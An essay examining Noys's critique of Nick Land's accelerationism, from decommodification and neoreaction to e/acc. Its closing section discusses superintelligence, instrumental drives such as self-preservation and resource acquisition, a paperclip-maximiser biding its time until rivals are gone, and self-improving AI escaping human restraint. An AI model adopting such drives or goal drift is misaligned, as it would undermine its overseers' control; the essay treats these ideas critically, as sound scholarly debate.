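Noys takes his image of stopping from Walter Benjamin, who compared revolution to pulling the emergency brake on a train. In 1932 Benjamin gave a radio talk for children about the Tay Bridge disaster of 1879, when a Scottish railway bridge collapsed in a storm and took a train with it. The driver of a second engine went out slowly to see what had happened, and braked just in time when the moonlight showed him a gap in the line. Noys concludes that the emergency brake is for a train whose track has gone.

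In practice he proposes decommodification, which means providing what people need without their having to buy it. He draws on Franco Barchiesi's study of South African workers after apartheid, who needed a job to count as full citizens but could not live on their wages after paying for healthcare, transport and housing. A hypothetical cleaner who earns £400 a week and spends £250 on rent, bus fares and childcare has £150 left and cannot refuse a bad shift. If public provision cut those costs to £100, she would have £300 left and could afford to refuse some. Noys therefore backs campaigns against privatisation and for benefits and public services, and cites the alliance of students and staff at the University of Sussex against outsourcing support work.

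This fits his diagnosis that people dream of merging with the machine because they have no other way to live, since giving them another way should weaken the dream. But taxes pay for public services, and most taxes come from wages and profits, so the proposal frees individuals from work more than it frees society. It also leaves open what the machines should be used for, a question left-wing accelerationists at least tried to answer.

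Land taunts critics of this kind as "transcendental miserablists", people who have no alternative to capitalism and merely resent it. Noys replies that accelerationists deal in misery too, but call it jouissance. Accelerationists also liken capital to the Shoggoth, a huge, shapeless creature in a story by Lovecraft, one of Land's favourite authors, and welcome its approach. Noys points out that in the story the Shoggoths were slaves, bred to do the Old Ones' heavy work, and that they rebelled. He is not asking for "a return to the human", and says his own programme is less fun than Land's.

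### Is anti-humanism really about work?

Noys's account of work only has to explain the appeal of Land's theory. Explaining that appeal does not show that the theory is false, but Noys argues that separately, in his discussion of the fetishism of capital. Vincent Le (2018), in *The Decline of Politics in the Name of Science?*, gives a quite different explanation, which is the best defence of Land on this point.

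According to Le, Land's target was always human-centred philosophy, above all Kant's. Kant held that people know things only as they appear to human minds, not as they are in themselves. Land thought this made humanity the measure of reality, and in 1992 he told philosophers to "avoid the vulgarity of anthropomorphism". Death interested him because reality continues after thought stops. He came to see capital, and the artificial intelligence it would build, as the force that would correct this human-centred view. On Le's reading, Land welcomed human extinction because it would remove that distortion, not because of the strain of working life.

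The dates favour Le, because Land was attacking Kant in the late 1980s, before he wrote about workers merging with machines. Noys's account is therefore unlikely to explain where Land's own anti-humanism came from. But the argument against Kant gives no reason to speed up markets, since any reality beyond human concepts exists under every economic system. Ray Brassier, who wrote his doctoral thesis at Warwick, draws a similar lesson from the eventual death of the sun, which will happen whether or not markets are deregulated. Le agrees with Brassier that Land was wrong to give capital this role. Noys can explain why capital seemed a better candidate than the sun, because Land's readers had to deal with capital every working day.

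Reza Negarestani's career also suggests that the attack on human-centred thought can lead away from Land's position. Le's *Spirit in the Crypt* describes how Negarestani began under Land's influence and then turned to a philosophy of mind built on reason. In TripleAmpersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), Negarestani is openly rude about positions shielded from rational criticism. Noys had met the same defence, since an accelerationist can always tell a critic that he has not gone far enough.

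In *Turing-cops and cyborg cat-women*, a review of *Malign Velocities* for 3:AM Magazine, Carl Cederström finds the book fair and hard to disagree with, but thinks it neglects Land's style. He reads Land as a satirist who obeys the market's demands so furiously that they become absurd. If so, Noys has mistaken satire for a sincere position. Some of Land's 1990s writing does work this way, and "meatgrinder" is a strange word to treat as a forecast for the labour market. But a satirist needs some distance from his target, and Land denied that anyone could stand outside capital. He also went on defending capitalism in plain prose long after he had stopped writing about cyborgs.

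Cederström thinks the university matters too. The CCRU worked against academic life from inside it, at a time when British higher education was becoming more professional and managed, and Cederström objects to reducing its members to confused postgraduates. Noys did call accelerationism a "postgraduate disorder", an illness of people with long educations and large debts who face the job market late, but he was describing the accelerationists of the 2010s and says little about Warwick. Filling this gap might help his argument, because if the CCRU was a revolt against what academic work was becoming, its anti-humanism did have something to do with labour.

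### Brassier's objection

Brassier made his own case against Land at the 2010 Goldsmiths event where Noys also spoke, though he admired much in Land's writings. Xenogothic's *XG Reading Group 2.2* (2021) quotes the talk's central question: "under what conditions could you will the impossibility of willing?" Land wanted people to intensify a process that would leave nobody able to want or do anything, and Brassier asked who was supposed to carry this out.

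A partial answer is that people could decide beforehand to clear the way for a process that would later do without them. A patient who agrees to a general anaesthetic likewise chooses, without paradox, a state in which she cannot will anything. But she agrees because she expects to wake up with her appendix out, and Land offers no one a reason of this kind. And if he holds that people are already only parts of the machine, they cannot make the decision beforehand.

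Le reports that Brassier also argues that capital, which Land thinks of as inhuman, depends on the ordinary greed and habits of traders, managers, workers and shoppers. Brassier calls these people its "indispensable support system". Anyone who tries to serve the inhuman process therefore ends up serving the aims of particular people, mostly rich ones.

This objection weakens Land's programme more than Noys's account of work does, and one can accept it without agreeing with Marx about where profit comes from. It does not count against Land's prediction that markets will build machines that replace people, because that could happen whether or not anyone could coherently want it.

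## Neoreaction, artificial intelligence and Noys's later revisions

In 2012 Land, by then living in Shanghai, published "The Dark Enlightenment", a long online essay against democracy in which he wrote sympathetically about people who believe that races differ in inherited ability. This politics doesn't strictly follow from his 1990s essays, but in them he had already dismissed the main reason for rejecting it, which is that people matter because they are people.

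### "The Dark Enlightenment"

Land builds on Curtis Yarvin, an American programmer who blogged about politics under the name Mencius Moldbug and founded neoreaction. He also borrows the economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe's argument that elected politicians, who control a country only briefly, have reason to use up its wealth before their successors can. For example, a government might own a forest that it can sell for £100 million or harvest slowly for £8 million a year. A minister who expects four years in office will see only £32 million from the harvest, so she sells. A king who means to leave the forest to his children keeps it, because after twelve and a half years the harvests will have earned more than the sale. Land adds that voters reward whoever hands out the most, so politicians and voters encourage each other to spend until the money is gone.

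Kings have a worse historical record than Hoppe's argument suggests. Philip II of Spain owned his realms in much the sense Hoppe had in mind, but he defaulted on his debts four times. Lenders later trusted the British Parliament more than they had trusted British monarchs.

Yarvin proposes running the state as a company. Shareholders own the country and appoint a chief executive, and the residents are customers who pay tax for a service. Land sums up their position as "No voice, free exit", using terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. A parent who dislikes a school can complain to the governors, which is voice, or move the child, which is exit. Land trusts exit because a company that loses customers has to improve. But a surgeon with savings and a second passport can leave much more easily than a cleaner with neither, and both need another country to let them in. A company-state would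 have little reason to please residents who cannot leave.

Yarvin calls the universities and the press "the Cathedral". He thinks they spread a single egalitarian creed, descended from Puritanism, without anybody directing them. Land accepts this and spends much of the essay on race in America, which he considers the subject the creed makes hardest to discuss. He ends by drawing on the biologist John Campbell to imagine people redesigning their own genes until they split into separate species. Racial nationalists who want their descendants to resemble them should find this prospect horrifying.

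### Why the machine had not escaped

Land explained how neoreaction fits with accelerationism in *Re-accelerationism*, a post on his blog Xenosystems. The novelist Charles Stross had joked that neoreactionaries and left-wing accelerationists were much alike. Land answered that neoreaction is "Accelerationism with a flat tire". He still thought capitalism would accelerate out of control if nothing stopped it, but he now believed that a brake had developed alongside it and was sustained by its growth. A growing economy yields more tax, for instance, which pays for more regulators, who slow the growth. Land identified this brake with the Cathedral.

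Engineers say that a control system is "hunting" when it keeps overshooting, as when a slow thermostat makes a room too hot and then too cold. Land expected politics to swing like this between crashes and recoveries while the underlying brake on capital kept tightening. He therefore rejected the idea that a collapse would set capital free, and wrote that "the cage can only be broken on the way up". His goal was a runaway process that he equated with an intelligence explosion, in which machines improve their own intelligence faster and faster, and he was unsure whether monarchs would help to achieve it.

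In "Meltdown", the forces slowing capitalism were losing, and the last date on Land's timetable was 2011. When that year passed without a meltdown, he had to explain the delay. He could do so with the concept of the Cathedral, but it would explain a delay of any length equally well, so his theory became harder to test.

The blogger who reposted *Re-accelerationism* objects, in Land's own terms, that nationalists who want to expel immigrants, bring back old factory jobs and restore traditional roles for women are also trying to return society to a familiar state, so they should count as part of the brake. This seems right, since deporting engineers slows the machine as surely as regulating it does. Land would concede some of this, because he dismissed white nationalism as populism. But the objection leaves him without a good reason to look for allies on the right in particular.

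### Noys on race and technology

Noys describes Land's political development in *Zones of Trauma* (2020), an essay on a late text by Deleuze about "societies of control". Deleuze had noticed that capitalism was starting to manage people by tracking and adjusting their movements instead of confining them. He credited Guattari with imagining a city where people open barriers with an electronic card, which may be refused on a particular day, while a computer tracks everyone's position. Noys is disturbed that flows of this kind, which Deleuze and Guattari had hoped would undo capitalism, appear here as a means of control. On Noys's account, Land avoids this discomfort by accepting that these flows and control are the same thing.

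Noys argues that Land's hostility to the left then led him to embrace authoritarian capitalism in China, and later to revive racial classification as a way of organising it. Noys covers this in one sentence and does not document the stages, but he has found a real inconsistency. Land had denied that loosening old ties must always mean tying people down again, yet he revived a way of doing so. Racial classification is the strictest kind of reterritorialization, because people cannot leave their ancestry as they can leave a village for a factory.

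In *Planetary Technology and Reactionary Accelerationism* (2023), Noys compares Land with two earlier thinkers, the Germans Martin Heidegger and Ernst Jünger. Heidegger, a philosopher who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, appeared to reject technology but hoped to pass through it to something beyond. Jünger, a writer, imagined the worker fused with the machine, and after the Second World War turned to the technology entrepreneur and to a detached individualist he called the "anarch". Noys thinks all three accepted technology on conditions that served an ethnic nationalism. He calls Land's version reactionary accelerationism, in which technology becomes a way to rank human groups and pseudo-science is used to make the ranking look natural.

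Land prefers small competing states and expects technology to break up existing races, so "nationalism" is the wrong word for his position. The charge that he ranks races is fair, because he defended "human biodiversity", the claim that races differ by inheritance in traits such as intelligence. Its supporters point out that test scores run in families and that average scores differ between groups. The geneticist Richard Lewontin showed why these facts don't establish that the difference between groups is inherited. If a farmer sows two handfuls of the same mixed seed, one in rich soil and one in poor, genes will explain the differences in height within each plot, but the difference in average height between the plots will be due entirely to the soil.

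Noys also warns about hyperstition, the CCRU's idea of a fiction that makes itself real. He writes that it seemed liberating to stop worrying about truth, but that governments and the extreme right have since put that freedom to other uses. A case from 2016 illustrates the danger. Thousands of people spread a false story online that a pizzeria in Washington was hiding abused children, and in December a man went there with a rifle to rescue them and fired it. Noys does not claim that anyone learned such methods from the CCRU, and his point does not depend on it. People who judge stories only by their effects can no longer make the plainest objection to this one, that it was false.

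### How far Land had moved

Land's 1988 essay "Kant, Capital, and the Prohibition of Incest" shows how far his politics later moved. It begins with apartheid, under which the South African government assigned Black citizens to supposedly self-governing "homelands", so a man could work all his life in a Johannesburg mine and still count as a foreigner there, without a vote. Land argued that rich countries treat the whole Third World the same way. A seamstress in Dhaka may sew shirts for London, but she has no say in British politics, and any unrest her poverty causes happens in Dhaka.

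Land's essay discusses Kant's question of how people can learn something new about the world and yet be certain of it beforehand. Kant answered that the mind supplies the form that any experience must take. Land compared this to an empire that wants foreign labour and goods but fixes in advance the terms on which foreigners may enter. He called the arrangement "inhibited synthesis" and thought that racism and the patriarchal family sustained it. In one of the essay's epigraphs, Nietzsche condemns nationalism and race hatred.

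By 2012 Land was recommending a version of what he had attacked in South Africa, this time for everyone. The residents of Yarvin's company-state would work and pay but not vote. They would be free to leave, which is an important difference, though of little use to people with nowhere to go. The company-state also comes close to completely removing politics from economic life, which Land had also criticized in 1988, calling it "an impossible megalomaniac fantasy".

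Maya Kronic holds that Land was never on the left. That is hard to reconcile with an essay in which he looked forward to "a radical international socialism" and a world without nations. The claim is more plausible for the 1990s, by which time he regarded socialism as nostalgia. In their introduction to Land's collected writings, Kronic and Brassier acknowledge that what he denounced in 1988 later "seems to become an object of veneration". They still find a "startling consistency" in his work, and suggest that readers surprised by the later Land had never believed he meant what he wrote.

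Land's temperament is consistent. In 1988 he wrote that a revolutionary war against a modern state "can only be fought in hell", and in a blog post of the 2010s he wrote that natural selection had built everything of value in hell. His argument also keeps the same structure, in which one thing stops another from breaking free. But in 1988 he counted racism among the restraints, and by 2012 he had replaced it with opposition to racism. Accepting the structure therefore doesn't commit anyone to either position on racism.

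McKenzie Wark, writing for Verso Books in 2017, declines to read Land's later positions as "always present in embryo", and thinks writers proceed without a clear plan and could have gone in other directions. The careers of Land's associates support this. Fisher, for example, began from many of the same ideas and moved left. Land also had to add a claim about inheritance to reach a ranking of races, and nothing in "Meltdown" supports that claim. But the 1990s essays made such a ranking harder to oppose, because someone who believes that only intelligence matters, and that human beings hold it back, has little basis for objecting to a proposal to rank people by intelligence.

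### Noys's second thoughts

In November 2025 Noys published *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, a preface to the second edition of *Malign Velocities*. He concedes that accelerationism has largely faded, especially on the left, and compares it to earlier avant-gardes such as Futurism, which also burned out. The movement was based on blogs and Twitter, which have since filled with bots and advertising. He finds that it survives mainly on the right, in two quite different forms.

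Noys's later revisions also address far-right violence. Some attackers use the word "accelerationism" for killings meant to hasten a racial conflict, as did the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019. Noys likens this to the "strategy of tension" in Italy in the 1970s, when neo-fascists hoped that violence would make the public welcome an authoritarian government. He treats the attacks as evidence that right accelerationism persists, but their connection with Land is thin. The attackers owe much more to American neo-Nazi writing of the 1980s, and they want a collapse, which Land had ruled out as a way of escape. Noys's old slogan for accelerationism, "the worse the better", fits them much more closely than it fit Land.

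The other form is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a technology-industry movement of the 2020s that wants AI developed quickly and with few restrictions. According to Noys, its supporters took ideas from Land and from science fiction, and hope to spread consciousness, or whatever replaces it, through the universe. The link to Land is easy to document, since the investor Marc Andreessen ended his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of 2023 with a long list of "patron saints" that includes Land, Nietzsche and the Futurist leader Marinetti, but also Adam Smith. E/acc's supporters are much more cheerful than Land and promise that people will be better off. Noys remarks that Gibson's nightmare of corporations that come alive has become an advertisement.

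In Noys's view, the Futurists, Land and e/acc all turn technology from a social fact into a mythical force, which obscures the question of who controls it. When a hospital buys software to plan its nurses' shifts, it matters whether managers, nurses or the supplier decide what the software should aim for. Someone who asks only whether AI will save or destroy mankind overlooks that question. Noys accepts that accelerationists were right to challenge the left's fear of technology, but thinks they mostly replaced it with love. He credits Harrison Fluss and Landon Frim's *Prometheus and Gaia* (2022) with showing that accelerationists and the ecological thinkers who oppose them both rely on myth.

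Noys also now thinks he underestimated Nietzsche, from whom accelerationists took their aggressive tone, their contempt for bourgeois life and their preference for myth over reason. He includes left-wing accelerationists, who, in a phrase he takes from the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács, combined "left ethics with right-wing epistemology". He admits that his own work had adopted a Nietzschean politics that depended on will and choice. He doesn't spell out how this weakens his argument, but if the case for pulling the emergency brake comes down to a decision to pull it, an accelerationist can decide otherwise, and neither has given the other a reason to change position.

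This generous admission improves Noys's position, but it is less convincing as an explanation of Land's move to the right. If Nietzsche influenced both the left and the right, his influence can't explain the difference between them, and in 1988 Land was quoting Nietzsche against racism.

### Can a superintelligence have any goal?

The preface discusses large language models and e/acc, but not superintelligence or alignment. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, and alignment is the problem of making an AI pursue the aims its makers intend. Land did write about both, and argued against the orthogonality thesis. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who named the thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. For example, a superintelligence that wanted only to make paperclips might turn people into paperclips even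 though it understood that they objected.

Land's reply, "Against Orthogonality", starts from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument, which Land's opponents accept, that nearly every goal gives a system reason to preserve itself, acquire resources, work efficiently and find new methods. Most people regard these drives as means. In the passage that the blogger Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land claims that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes", because final goals have only ever arisen in nature when a means became an end in itself. A miser, for example, began saving so that he could eat but now goes hungry to save more. Because intelligence improves every other means, Land expects it to become the goal that advanced minds pursue for its own sake.

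But the miser does have a final goal, and a peculiar one. Other people have come to love chess or music, which began as a means to something else. If goals form this way, they should vary greatly, which is roughly what Bostrom believes.

Land also argued that a mind able to redesign itself would change its goals. He imagined offering Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values unpredictably. Land argued that refusing the pill would mean trusting something else over intelligence as a guide to doing right, which he thought self-defeating. But Gandhi could also look for a safer pill, or first think harder about which of his values he would be willing to lose.

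*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a recent defence of Land, makes a more careful case. Its author grants that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible but doubts that it would last. It would have to preserve its concept of a paperclip through every major change in its understanding of physics, while competing with rivals that wanted only more intelligence and had no such concept to preserve. But a patient paperclip-maker can put off making paperclips and devote everything to growth until it has no rivals left. The author takes this possibility seriously, and also says it would count against Land if researchers found that more capable models keep the literal goals of their training even as their picture of the world changes.

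Even if competition did favour the kind of minds Land describes, it would not follow that anyone should help them. Negarestani, in his essay for TripleAmpersand, accuses Land of assuming that whatever survives deserves to. He adds that people can change the conditions that determine what survives. For example, if courts made AI developers pay for the harm their systems do, different systems would succeed. Pollack reaches a similar conclusion more simply. He sides "with the monkeys", reasoning that if nature contains no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own.

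Noys's question about control can be asked about Land's runaway process in the case of AI research, although Noys does not apply his argument there himself. If a company let its AI models do most of the work of designing their successors, this would come close to the self-improving loop that Land described, even if people still supervised the work. But the company's managers could still hold back the next model until they trusted it. If its rivals carried on, the delay might gain very little time. Whether all the developers together could gain more would depend on who had the power to make them stop.
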